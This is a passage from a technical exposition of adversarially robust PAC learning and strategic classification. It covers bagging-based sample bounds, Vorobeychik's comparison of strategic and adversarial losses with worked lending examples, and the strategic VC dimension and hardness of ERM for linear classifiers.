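Now suppose every input has the label "accept" and only 200 of the 300 inputs, chosen at random, occur in the population. One rule has all its weak spots near the other 100, so its robust error is zero. The learner sees at most 100 of the 200 inputs that occur. It can choose a rule with no weak spots near the inputs it has seen, but that rule's 100 weak spots must then lie near unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs occur in the population, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, at least 50 weak spots therefore lie near the 200 inputs that occur, so the average robust error is at least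 a quarter.

Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every sample size into one class. This class still has VC dimension 1, but no proper learner can robustly learn it from any number of examples. Robust ERM is a proper learner, so it fails even though it fits every sample perfectly. Perfect optimisation would therefore not always help, though this does not prove that networks overfit for the same reason.

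An improper learner can solve the problem easily. In the example, it can accept every point, a rule that has zero robust error but is not in the class. It can also find this rule by taking a majority vote of any three different rules in the class, because at most one of them rejects a given point.

Montasser and colleagues prove that voting among several rules can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the reachable sets are. They run robust ERM on many small parts of the sample and combine the resulting rules by boosting, which concentrates each round on the points that earlier rules got wrong. Finite VC dimension is not always necessary. If an attacker can turn any input into any other, only a constant rule can be robust, so in the realisable setting one example is enough to learn even the class of all possible rules.

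The 2019 theorem's bound on the number of examples is of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension and d* is the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of rules and inputs. It is the largest number of rules in H for which every pattern of acceptances and rejections occurs on some input. For thresholds, d* is 1, because no score passes the higher of two cut-offs and fails the lower. For linear classifiers, d* is about as large as d. In the worst case, though, it is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d is 10. The theorem thus left open whether robust learning sometimes needs exponentially more examples than ordinary learning.

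### The 2026 bounds

It does not. In August 2026, Montasser proved that, for every class of VC dimension d and every choice of reachable sets, an improper learner needs only on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realisable setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same bound independently a month later by a different method. They also proved that (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough in the agnostic setting, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. AI models contributed to the ideas behind both papers.

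No general bound can grow more slowly, because when N(x) contains only x, robust learning is ordinary learning, which already requires this many examples in the worst case. Robustness therefore multiplies the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor.

The bounds do not depend on the size of the reachable sets either. When each set has at most k points, earlier work had shown that a single run of robust ERM needs on the order of d·log(k)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Voting removes this dependence on k. Proper learners cannot avoid it entirely, since Montasser and colleagues found classes for which the number of examples they need grows with log k.

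### Binomial bagging and why it works

Both 2026 proofs use bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random parts of a sample and lets them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri call their version binomial bagging. For a sample of m examples, it works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin for each example and keep the example if the coin lands heads.
2. Run robust ERM on the kept examples.
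3. Do this for all 2^m possible sets of kept examples, and accept an input if at least half of the resulting rules accept it.

The proof for the realisable setting leaves out each example i in turn, runs binomial bagging on the other m − 1, and checks whether the vote errs anywhere in N(xᵢ). Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it does so for at most 60d of the m examples, however large m is. Because the examples are independent draws from the population, the vote is as likely to err on a left-out example as on a new one. The average robust error after training on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m.

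For each of the q examples, we pick a point zᵢ in N(xᵢ) where the vote without example i is wrong. We keep these points fixed for the rest of the proof, so only q points matter, however large the reachable sets are.

**Many rules fail at many of these points.** Half of the possible sets of kept examples leave out example i. The vote over these sets is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of their rules, and therefore at least a quarter of all 2^m rules, are wrong there. This holds for each of the q points, so the rules are wrong at an average of at least q/4 points each. Therefore, at least one sixteenth of the rules are wrong at q/5 points or more. If fewer were, the average would be below q/4 even if each of those rules were wrong at all q points.

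**The rules produce few distinct error patterns.** Each rule has an error pattern, the set of the q points it gets wrong. Arbitrary rules could produce 2^q patterns, but these rules all belong to H, which has VC dimension d. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the number of patterns M is therefore at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d. At least 2^m/16 sets produce a rule with q/5 or more errors, so some single pattern with that many errors must come from at least 2^m/(16M) sets.

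The crucial step uses the realisable setting, where some rule in H makes no robust errors on the sample. Robust ERM therefore always finds a rule that makes none on the examples kept. If example i is kept, the rule is correct everywhere in N(xᵢ), including at zᵢ, so a rule that is wrong at zᵢ must have come from a set that left out example i. All the sets that produce the common pattern must then leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such sets.

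**Compare the two counts.** The common pattern comes from at least 2^m/(16M) sets and at most 2^(m − q/5), which gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

For fixed d, the left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q. The inequality fails once q reaches 60d. With d = 1 and q = 60, for example, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610.

Ordinary ERM on the kept examples would guarantee a correct answer at xᵢ but not at zᵢ, so the proof would fail. Robust ERM guarantees a correct answer at every point in the reachable set, so the proof does not depend on the set's shape or size. The strategic loss gives no such guarantee, because a creditworthy applicant needs only one accepted point within reach.

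The bound of 60d/m holds on average over samples. For a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first quarter of the sample and to every longer initial part except the whole sample. The final classifier takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. It can err at a point only if at least half of them do, so its robust error is at most twice their average. The constants are large, and even with d = 1, the bound of 60d/m guarantees an average error of 5 per cent only after about 1,200 examples.

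In the agnostic setting, even the best rule in H may make robust errors on the sample, so keeping an example no longer forces correctness. But robust ERM still makes no more errors on the kept examples than the best rule for the full sample does. A coin toss decided which examples to keep, and the VC dimension limits how much worse a rule chosen from H can do on the omitted ones. The learner also stops rounding the vote at one half. It uses the first two thirds of the sample to calculate average vote shares and the last third to decide how large a share an input needs for acceptance. If the best rule has robust error R, the learner's extra error is at most of order

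√(R·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

When R is close to zero, the first term almost disappears and the learner needs about as few examples as in the realisable setting.

### How many times robust ERM must run

Binomial bagging over every possible subset is a tool for proofs, since even 30 examples would require more than a billion runs of robust ERM. Randomly sampling subsets makes the number of runs manageable, but the vote shares are then only estimates. These estimates must be accurate at every input at once, and the number of runs this requires depends on the dual VC dimension d*.

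Montasser uses bagging, drawing random samples with replacement from initial parts of the data, running robust ERM on each and taking a majority vote. He proves that on the order of d* + log(1/δ) runs are enough. The 2019 method needed on the order of m^d runs, plus much other computation. It also had to run its boosting rounds in sequence, whereas the bagging runs are independent and can be done in parallel.

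A learner that can access H only through robust ERM cannot avoid the dependence on d*. For every d, Montasser constructs classes with the largest possible dual dimension, d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. He shows that any learner limited to d* − 1 runs of robust ERM has, on at least one of these classes, a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it gets.

In these classes, for any d* − 1 rules that the learner has obtained, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels that each rule treats alike. However the learner combines these rules, it cannot determine from them which of the two inputs to accept. Since the attacker can steer cases to such inputs, the learner does little better than guessing.

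Ordinary learning has no comparable requirement, since a majority vote of three ERM runs achieves the optimal number of examples. Robust learning can therefore need exponentially more computation than ordinary learning even when it needs no more examples. For linear classifiers, where d* is about as large as d, the number of runs is modest.

For neural networks, each run would be a complete round of adversarial training, which does not solve robust ERM exactly. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether combining several such networks would reduce robust overfitting.

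### Why robustness can still need more data

Despite its title, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) does not contradict the 2026 theorems. Its result concerns particular distributions, whereas a PAC bound concerns the worst distribution for a class.

In their main model, each input is a list of p numbers and its label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each number equals the label times a fixed coefficient, typically of size about 1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of order p^(1/4). One example is enough for ordinary learning. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, which errs at most 1 per cent of the time if the noise is not too large. The weights are very noisy, but most of the noise cancels when the classifier adds up p terms.

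An attacker who can change every number by r prevents this cancellation. As in the example with two features, the attack lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise, so this sum is of order p^(5/4), while the useful part of the score is of order p. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the useful part exceeds the amount the attack subtracts once n is larger than about r²√p.

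Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for moderate r and that no algorithm can succeed with fewer, up to a factor of log p. For a fixed r, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while ordinary learning still needs only one example. Bagging cannot avoid this growth, because the lower bound also covers improper learners.

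The two results are compatible because the 2018 distribution is unusually easy for ordinary learning. Linear classifiers of this kind have VC dimension p, so for a fixed error their worst-case bound is of order p examples, with or without an attacker. On the 2018 distribution, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √p, both well below p. Robustness can therefore require many more examples on a particular distribution without raising the worst-case bound by more than a constant factor.

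This also explains why the 2026 theorems do not rule out the poor generalisation on CIFAR-10. The VC dimension of a large network far exceeds the 50,000 training images, so the worst-case bound is uninformative even for ordinary training. A network's performance on real images depends on their distribution and on the training method.

The need for extra examples can disappear when the data have a different form. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues let every feature be either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But one example is again enough if the learner first rounds each feature to 1 or −1, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. This may partly explain why MNIST has been so much easier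 than CIFAR-10.

When robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, the additional ones may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into ordinary inaccuracy and instability, which is how often an allowed change alters the classifier's answer. Measuring instability requires only inputs, because the learner compares the classifier's answers with one another, not with the true labels. Zhai and colleagues proved that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need almost as few labelled examples as ordinary learning. In their experiments, unlabelled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

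## Whether strategic and adversarial classification are the same problem

Vorobeychik thinks that nearly all common versions of strategic classification are "mathematically identical to adversarial machine learning". If he is right, a lender could use the training methods and guarantees that image researchers developed, and much of the separate theory would be redundant. His argument has four premises.

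The first concerns the person who changes the input. An attacker who wants a classifier f to output a target label t looks for the change δ that solves

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) subject to c(δ) ≤ r,

where L is the prediction error measured against the target, c is the cost of the change and r is the budget. A rejected applicant looks for an affordable δ with f(x + δ) = 1, which is the same problem with t = 1. Accepted applicants leave their features alone, but Vorobeychik notes that malware detection works the same way, since only the authors of malicious programs want to disguise them.

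The second premise is that the two literatures differ mainly in their usual cost functions, which are norms in adversarial classification and separable or linear costs in strategic classification. Vorobeychik attributes this difference to a preference for mathematical convenience in strategic classification.

The other two premises answer the objection that the game between lender and applicant is not zero-sum, because applicants want to get loans rather than to cause errors. Vorobeychik replies that maximising error is only a proxy for what real attackers want, but that it has worked well in adversarial machine learning anyway. He adds that adversarial training can use altered inputs from any source, including a model of how human attackers behave.

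He excludes scarce places, incentive compatibility and advice to rejected applicants from his claim, so it is about the core problem of training a classifier that stays accurate when inputs change.

The premise about costs has become easier to accept since he wrote. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, call the ℓ2 norm by far the most common cost in strategic classification, and Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, report that most work uses linear classifiers and ℓ2 costs. Applicants and attackers can therefore have the same reachable sets, in which case any remaining difference between the two problems must come from something other than those sets.

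### The two losses side by side

The strategic and robust losses are easier to compare when written out separately for each label, with z standing for any point in N(x). For a negative example (y = 0), accepting z is the error, so

strategic loss = max { h(z) : z in N(x) } and robust loss = max { h(z) : z in N(x) }.

For a positive example (y = 1), rejecting z is the error, so

strategic loss = min { 1 − h(z) : z in N(x) } but robust loss = max { 1 − h(z) : z in N(x) }.

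The two losses are identical on negative examples, since an applicant who will default wants the loan, and granting it is the mistake an attacker wants. They differ on positive examples, where the strategic loss is 0 if h accepts at least one point within the applicant's reach, while the robust loss is 0 only if h accepts every such point. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) accordingly notes that strategic behaviour harms the learner only on negative examples. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, describe negative users as acting against the system and positive users as cooperating with it.

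The table lists every case. Its fourth column covers a third possibility, in which positives never move.

| Points of N(x) that h accepts | Negative: strategic and robust loss | Positive: strategic loss | Positive: loss if they stay put | Positive: robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Some, but not x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Some, including x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

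Lechner and Urner's proposed loss for discouraging manipulation belongs in the fourth column. They describe it as a one-sided version of the adversarial loss, in which a negative example keeps its whole reachable set and the set for a positive example x contains only x.

Malware and spam detection belong there too. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) add the ordinary loss on benign messages to the loss on malicious ones after the attacker has altered them. With the 0-1 loss, and attackers who evade the filter whenever they can, this is the same as Lechner and Urner's loss. So the comparison with malware supports Vorobeychik only in part. A harmless program that the detector wrongly flags stays unchanged, but a creditworthy applicant whom the lender wrongly rejects opens more credit cards. If the author of the harmless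 program rewrote it until the detector let it through, malware detection would be exactly strategic classification.

The first premise is therefore true of the person who moves, but it does not specify the target t. In strategic classification t is 1 for everybody, while in the adversarial case it is whichever label is wrong. For the learner's problem, Vorobeychik uses the usual min-max objective, which takes the worst change for every training example, including the positives, and so changes their target from 1 to the wrong label. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) keeps both cases in one model by letting preferences vary between people.

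### A valid guarantee against a worse benchmark

Since a minimum never exceeds a maximum over the same set, the strategic loss never exceeds the robust loss on any example. The same holds for their averages over the population, and the table gives the exact difference:

robust error − strategic error = share of people who are positive and can reach both accepted and rejected points.

Any robustness guarantee therefore also holds against strategic applicants with the same reachable sets. If a lender's robust error is at most 10 per cent, applicants who game the rule cannot push its error above 10 per cent, whatever mixture of labels they want. The lender can use this bound without knowing their preferences.

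The trouble is in what the learner compares itself with. Suppose a learner returns a classifier g whose robust error is within ε of the lowest in H. Then

strategic error of g ≤ robust error of g ≤ (lowest robust error in H) + ε.

The lender would like the right-hand side to contain the lowest strategic error in H, which may be far smaller.

An example with two people shows how much smaller the strategic error can be. A negative starts at 0 and a positive at 1, with equal weight, and each can move by up to 1 in either direction. The lender publishes a cut-off of 1.5. The negative can reach only 1 and is rejected. The positive moves to 1.5 and is accepted, so the strategic error is 0.

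Against an attacker, every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2, because both people can reach the point 0.5. A classifier that accepts 0.5 has a robust loss of 1 on the negative, and one that rejects it has a robust loss of 1 on the positive. The cut-off of 1.5 classifies both people correctly in the strategic setting only because the positive moves to reach it. If nobody moves, it rejects the positive at 1, so its clean error is also 1/2.

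The cut-off of 1.5 has the lowest possible robust error, 1/2, but a robust learner need not choose it, because rejecting everyone and accepting everyone also have a robust error of 1/2. If the weights change slightly, to 0.51 for the positive and 0.49 for the negative, the lowest robust error is 0.49, and a classifier attains it only by accepting every point the positive can reach, from 0 to 2. Every such classifier also accepts the negative at 0, so a learner that solved the robust problem perfectly would have a strategic error of 49 per cent, while the cut-off of 1.5 would still have none.

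The budget also matters. When the budget is below 0.5, the two reachable sets do not meet, and a cut-off of 0.5 has no robust error. When the budget is 0.5 or more, the lowest possible robust error is 1/2. If positives do not move, as in malware detection, the learner can avoid all errors until the budget reaches 1, when the negative can reach the positive's position. If positives move to gain acceptance, the learner can avoid all errors at every budget r by using a cut-off of r + 0.5.

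*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns the argument about the point 0.5 into an exact formula for the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve on two equally common classes. Suppose negatives are matched with positives, and each pair scores 0 if its reachable sets overlap and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest average score over all matchings, the lowest robust error is (1 − C)/2. In the example with equal weights, the only pair overlaps, so C is 0 and the error is 1/2. With an extra negative at −5 and an extra positive at 6, the lowest-scoring matching has one overlapping pair out of two, so C is 1/2 and the error is 1/4.

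When everyone wants acceptance, overlap between the points that positives and negatives can reach does not in itself cause errors. A classifier with no strategic error exists exactly when every positive can reach some point that no negative can reach. If this condition holds, the lender can accept only the points that no negative can reach. The condition is necessary because accepting any other point would let a negative in. If the original example had a second negative at 2, the positive could reach only points between 0 and 2, and at least one negative could reach each of them. No rule the lender published would then classify all three people correctly. Strategic classification is therefore easier than robust classification on the same data, but it can still be harder than ordinary classification.

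### Linear classifiers under one budget

With a linear classifier the difference takes a very simple form. Let h accept x when w·x ≥ b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and let everyone be able to move by up to r in some norm. The most that a move of length 1 can add to the score w·x is the dual norm of the weights,

‖w‖* = max { w·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }.

The dual norm ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights for the ℓ∞ norm and the ordinary length of w for the ℓ2 norm. A move within the budget can raise or lower anyone's score by at most r‖w‖*, and some move achieves this maximum. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove the corresponding bound for any cost that increases with a norm.

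Strategic applicants use only the upward move. Someone at x gets in if w·x + r‖w‖* ≥ b, so the effective classifier is

accept x when w·x ≥ b − r‖w‖*.

The weights are the same and only the intercept has changed. The learner can undo this by publishing b + r‖w‖* instead of b, just as the lender earlier raised its cut-off from 600 to 650. So the lowest strategic error among linear classifiers equals the lowest clean error. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that gaming does not make the problem statistically harder when the learner knows how people will respond.

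An attacker uses both moves. The classifier is safe on a positive only if w·x − r‖w‖* ≥ b, and on a negative only if w·x + r‖w‖* < b. Everyone whose score satisfies

b − r‖w‖* ≤ w·x < b + r‖w‖*

counts as an error, whatever their label. Changing b slides this band along without narrowing it, and multiplying w and b by a constant changes nothing. The learner can only look for a direction w and an intercept b that leave few people inside the band, and if the data have no such gap, it has to accept the errors.

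In the earlier example of an attack, the rule accepted when 2x₁ − x₂ was at least 0, and a move could change this score by up to 1.2. If the people moving are applicants who want to be accepted, the learner can raise the cut-off to 1.2 without losing accuracy. But an attacker facing the original cut-off of 0 can change the decision for everyone who scores from −1.2 up to 1.2.

The loss from this depends on how many people are near the boundary. Suppose negatives' scores are normally distributed with mean −2 and positives' scores with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The groups are equally large, and everyone can move their score by 1.

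| Published cut-off | Clean error | Strategic error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 8.0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% |

Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem for normal distributions implies that no classifier has a robust error below 15.9 per cent in this example. A lender that solved the robust problem would publish a cut-off of 0 and could guarantee an error of at most 15.9 per cent. With strategic applicants, the error at that cut-off would be 8.0 per cent, and raising the cut-off by 1 would reduce it to 2.3 per cent. A lender that ignored manipulation would also publish a cut-off of 0. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that, for two normal classes of equal size and the same spread, the classifier with the lowest clean error also has the lowest robust error under the ℓ2 norm.

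They prove that no classifier minimises both strategic and adversarial error when one class is larger. If 90 per cent of applicants are positive and everything else stays the same, the best cut-off for clean data falls to −0.55. A lender facing strategic applicants should add 1 and publish 0.45. A lender facing an attacker should instead lower it to −1.10, because the attacker can get cases near the cut-off misclassified, and misclassifying some of the few defaulters adds less error than misclassifying some of the many good borrowers. If the second lender's applicants turned out to be strategic, its error would be 5.4 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent if it had ignored manipulation and 1.2 per cent with the best cut-off.

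This example is about as favourable to strategic classification as possible. It assumes that the lender knows the budget and that the budget is the same for everyone. The two groups of applicants described earlier could raise their scores by 50 and 25 points, so a cut-off of 650 was right for the first group, but the second would have needed 625. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also warn that the shift applies to the classifier with the lowest 0-1 error. Shifting a classifier that minimises a smooth substitute for that error on unmanipulated data need not give a good strategic classifier.

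The boundary must also be straight. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) prove that if people can move by r in any direction, a boundary with curvature κ at a well-behaved point becomes an effective boundary with curvature κ/(1 + rκ). For example, if a lender accepts everyone inside a disc of radius ρ, the effective classifier accepts a disc of radius ρ + r, so the curvature falls from 1/ρ to 1/(ρ + r). A lender that wants to accept a disc of radius 3 when people can move by 1 can publish a disc of radius 2. But if the people who will repay fill a disc of radius 0.5 with defaulters all around it, no published rule can accept exactly those people, because the smallest region that a rule can effectively accept is a disc of radius 1. This limit applies even to a neural network that could draw any boundary on unmanipulated data. The strategic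 learner then does worse than on clean data because it cannot produce the boundary it wants, whereas the robust learner does worse because it misclassifies people near the boundary on both sides, wherever it draws the boundary.

### Which premises survive

The premise about cost functions holds, but it supports Vorobeychik's conclusion less than he supposes. In all the examples above, applicants and attackers have the same norm and the same budget, yet the best cut-offs for the two problems still differ. The premise that both solve a bounded search for a target label holds for the individual who moves. For the learner, it holds for negatives but fails for positives, because the two problems assign positives opposite targets.

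The reply to the zero-sum objection is right that error-maximisation is a proxy everywhere, and a safe one. Ehrenberg and colleagues treat an adversary as a strategic opponent whose payoff is the learner's loss. Training against the adversary then means preparing for the worst of all possible payoffs, which they consider needlessly conservative. Such caution seems reasonable for images, where there is usually no label that every picture's owner wants. But a lender knows that applicants want to be approved, and error-maximisation ignores this. Its success on images is therefore weak evidence that it suits loans. In the example above, when most applicants were creditworthy, it did worse than doing nothing.

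The premise about adversarial training correctly describes the procedure. Li and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier, compute how each malicious example would respond to it, add the altered copies to the training data, and retrain until no new copies appear. The responses can come from any rule, including a record of what real attackers did. If the procedure stops, its final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest loss any classifier of the chosen type could achieve on the training data after evasion. This holds because the final data contain every malicious example's response to the final classifier, and leftover copies from earlier rounds can only add to the loss. On Enron emails with 30 binary features, the retrained filter did nearly as well as one optimised directly against the spammer, and took far less time to compute.

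But the choice of responses determines which problem the procedure solves. In the two-point example, suppose the learner first tries a cut-off of 1. The negative moves to 1, so the training data now contain the score 1 with both labels. Cut-offs of 1, 1.5 and 3 each make one error on these data, which therefore give no reason to prefer 1.5. The cut-off of 1.5 differs from the other two because the positive would move to meet it, but a procedure that alters only malicious examples never generates that move. Evaluating each cut-off on both people's best responses does identify 1.5 as the best of the three. Vorobeychik could fairly say that his premise allows this. But the learner would then be minimising the strategic loss instead of the min-max objective that adversarial training was designed to approximate, so it remains to be seen whether the usual gradient steps still work.

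## One model in which each person prefers some label

The strategic and robust losses differ only because creditworthy applicants want to be accepted, while an attacker wants them rejected. Sundaram and colleagues put both problems into one model by making each person's preferred label part of the data.

They describe a person by a triple (x, y, r). As before, x stands for the features and y for the true label. The number r is how much more the person values acceptance than rejection, and it is negative for someone who prefers rejection. Given a published classifier h, the person moves to the point z that maximises

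r·h(z) − c(x, z).

When costs are distances, the absolute value of r is the budget from the earlier examples, and its sign shows which label the person prefers.

Sundaram and colleagues illustrate mixed preferences with the rules for who could get a COVID-19 test early in the pandemic. People who had paid leave or could work from home wanted a test to learn whether they were infected. Some low-income people without paid leave preferred not to be tested because they feared losing their income.

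The learner needs to know r for the people in the training data but not for new people. Sundaram and colleagues think a learner could estimate r in practice, for example from how much a loan matters to someone, but they leave open how errors in these estimates would affect the classifier.

Different sets R of permitted values for r give different problems:

| R | How people behave | Problem |
|---|---|---|
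| {0} | Nobody moves, provided that every move costs something | Ordinary learning |
| {1} | Everyone wants acceptance equally | Standard strategic classification |
| {−1, 1} | Everyone wants one of the labels, all equally strongly | Includes adversarial classification |

Adversarial classification is the part of the case R = {−1, 1} in which everyone wants the wrong label, so r is −1 for positives and 1 for negatives. The case also includes people who want the correct label, such as a creditworthy applicant who wants a loan. The 2021 conference paper stated that the model "becomes" adversarial classification when R is {−1, 1}, but the 2023 journal version more accurately uses "encompasses".

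### The strategic VC dimension

People with the same features can now want different things, so the effective classifier assigns to each pair (x, r) the label that a person with that x and r ends up with. The strategic VC dimension of H is the VC dimension of these effective classifiers, which is the largest n for which some n pairs can receive all 2ⁿ patterns of labels as h ranges over H.

Suppose the lender uses a threshold a and changing the score by one point costs 1. A person is accepted exactly when x + r ≥ a, whichever label they want. Someone at 600 with r = 30 gets the same decision as someone at 630 who never moves, and someone at 640 with r = −30 the same as someone at 610 who never moves. Because the decision depends only on x + r, the strategic VC dimension of thresholds is 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension.

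Because the strategic loss is the 0-1 loss of the effective classifier, the usual agnostic bound for ERM applies, with the strategic VC dimension in place of the ordinary one. The bound requires people's true labels to stay fixed when they move. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* proves that a class with finite strategic VC dimension may not be learnable if people can improve by moving.

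In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) had already defined a version of the VC dimension for attacks. They replace each classifier h with a corrupted version, which accepts x if h accepts every point in N(x), rejects x if h rejects every point in N(x), and otherwise gives a special output that always counts as wrong. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled points on which these corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of errors.

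The strategic dimension is defined by patterns of outcomes and the adversarial one by patterns of errors, but Sundaram and colleagues prove that they are equal when every preference is either r or −r, for some fixed r above zero, and N(x) contains the points that cost at most r to reach. Suppose that H can produce every pattern of outcomes for some n people, and that each person's true label is the one they do not want. A person who wants acceptance is then a negative, and is accepted exactly when h accepts some point in N(x), which is also when h makes a robust error. A person who wants rejection is a positive, and is rejected exactly when h rejects some point in N(x), which is again a robust error. Each pattern of outcomes therefore corresponds to one pattern of errors, so H can also produce all 2ⁿ patterns of errors. The same argument gives the converse if we start with n labelled points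 on which every pattern of errors occurs and let each person want the label opposite to their own.

### How costs and preferences affect the dimension

If costs are separable and nobody is indifferent between the labels, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, however complex H is. A person can reach the points z with c₂(z) ≤ c₁(x) + |r|, so any two people's reachable sets are nested. If two people want the same label, the one with the larger set gets it whenever the other does, so H cannot produce all four labelings of the pair. Among any three people, at least two want the same label, so H cannot shatter three people. If everyone wants acceptance, the dimension is at most 1.

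Sundaram and colleagues consider separable costs too restrictive, because they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. For example, a student with 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature could pass for one with the marks reversed at no cost, or the second student could pass for the first. They therefore focus on linear classifiers with costs derived from a norm.

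If everyone has the same norm and the set of preferences is bounded, the strategic VC dimension of linear classifiers with d features is d + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension.

The earlier condition for acceptance, w·x + r‖w‖* ≥ b, still applies when r is negative. The proof starts by scaling the weights so that ‖w‖* = 1, which means person i is accepted when w·xᵢ − b + rᵢ ≥ 0. As w and b vary, the n values of w·xᵢ − b lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions, and the preferences shift that space by a fixed amount. With more than d + 1 people, there are therefore coefficients uᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of uᵢ(w·xᵢ − b + rᵢ) is the same for every classifier. If this constant is positive, reversing the sign of every uᵢ makes it negative. No classifier can then accept everyone with a positive coefficient and reject everyone with a negative one, because the sum would be positive.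 Ties need a separate argument.

Cullina and colleagues had proved the same value for attackers. Both results also cover features that people can change for free. A useful classifier must give these features zero weight, so each one lowers the dimension by 1.

When each person has their own norm, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, even if everyone has r = 1. Sundaram and colleagues place n people at the centre of a circle and choose 2ⁿ points on the circle, one for each possible group of these people. Each person can reach the points of the groups that include them, the mirror images of those points, and everything between, but no other group's point. For any group, some straight line separates its point from all the others. If the learner accepts only the side containing that point, exactly the members of that group get in. With two people, the learner can use the four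 lines to accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither.

This construction requires reachable sets of many different shapes. Differences in size alone are not enough, because doubling someone's costs has the same effect on their behaviour as halving r. The two groups of applicants described earlier, who could raise their scores by up to 50 and 25 points, therefore have the same cost function in this model but different values of r, so the result for a common norm applies to them.

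For other classes, a mixture of strong and weak preferences can raise the dimension even when everyone has the same cost function. In another construction by Sundaram and colleagues, the inputs are n people, numbered 1 to n, and every possible group of them. Each rule accepts a single group. Person i's cost of moving is i for a group that includes them and i + 1 for one that does not. If person i values acceptance at exactly i, they will move only to a group that includes them. The learner can then admit any set of people by accepting the matching group, so the strategic VC dimension is n. But if everyone values acceptance at the same whole number k, people numbered below k will move to any accepted group and people numbered above k will not move at all, so the learner's choice of group affects only person k. The ordinary and adversarial VC dimensions are both 1.

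### When ERM is fast for linear classifiers

A learner may have enough examples and still be unable to find a good classifier in reasonable time. Minimising the training error of a linear classifier is NP-hard in the agnostic setting, even if nobody manipulates. Sundaram and colleagues therefore consider the realisable setting, in which some linear classifier makes no errors once everyone has responded. Without manipulation, the realisable problem is easy because each example adds one linear inequality that w and b must satisfy.

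Finding a linear classifier that makes no errors remains easy when everyone wants the wrong label. If a positive wants rejection, the classifier must accept every point z that this person can reach, so w·z ≥ b at each one. If a negative wants acceptance, w·z < b must hold at every reachable point. These inequalities are all linear in w and b, so the solutions form a convex set, which standard methods can search in polynomial time. This holds even if the reachable sets differ in size and shape from person to person.

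A person whose true label is positive and who wants to be accepted needs only one accepted point within reach, so averaging two rules that each accept them can produce a rule that rejects them. Suppose such a person starts at 0 and will move by up to 1. They can get accepted if the learner accepts z ≥ 1 or if it accepts z ≤ −1. Written in the form w·z ≥ b, these rules have weights 1 and −1 and the same cut-off of 1. Their average has weight 0 and cut-off 1, so it rejects everyone.

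Sundaram and colleagues call preferences *adversarial* if every negative has r ≥ 0 and every positive has r ≤ 0. Preferences are *essentially adversarial* if every negative's r is at least as large as every positive's, so negatives want acceptance at least as much as positives do. Standard strategic classification, where everyone has r = 1, is essentially adversarial but not adversarial. The table shows how hard ERM is in each case when costs come from norms.

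| Preferences | Same norm for everyone | Norms that differ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Polynomial time | Polynomial time, but the dimension can be infinite |
| Essentially adversarial | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Arbitrary | NP-hard | NP-hard |

With a common norm, an essentially adversarial problem is an adversarial one with a different cut-off. Choose a number m that is at least as large as every positive's r and no larger than any negative's. The condition for acceptance, w·x + r‖w‖* ≥ b, is equivalent to

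w·x + (r − m)‖w‖* ≥ b − m‖w‖*.

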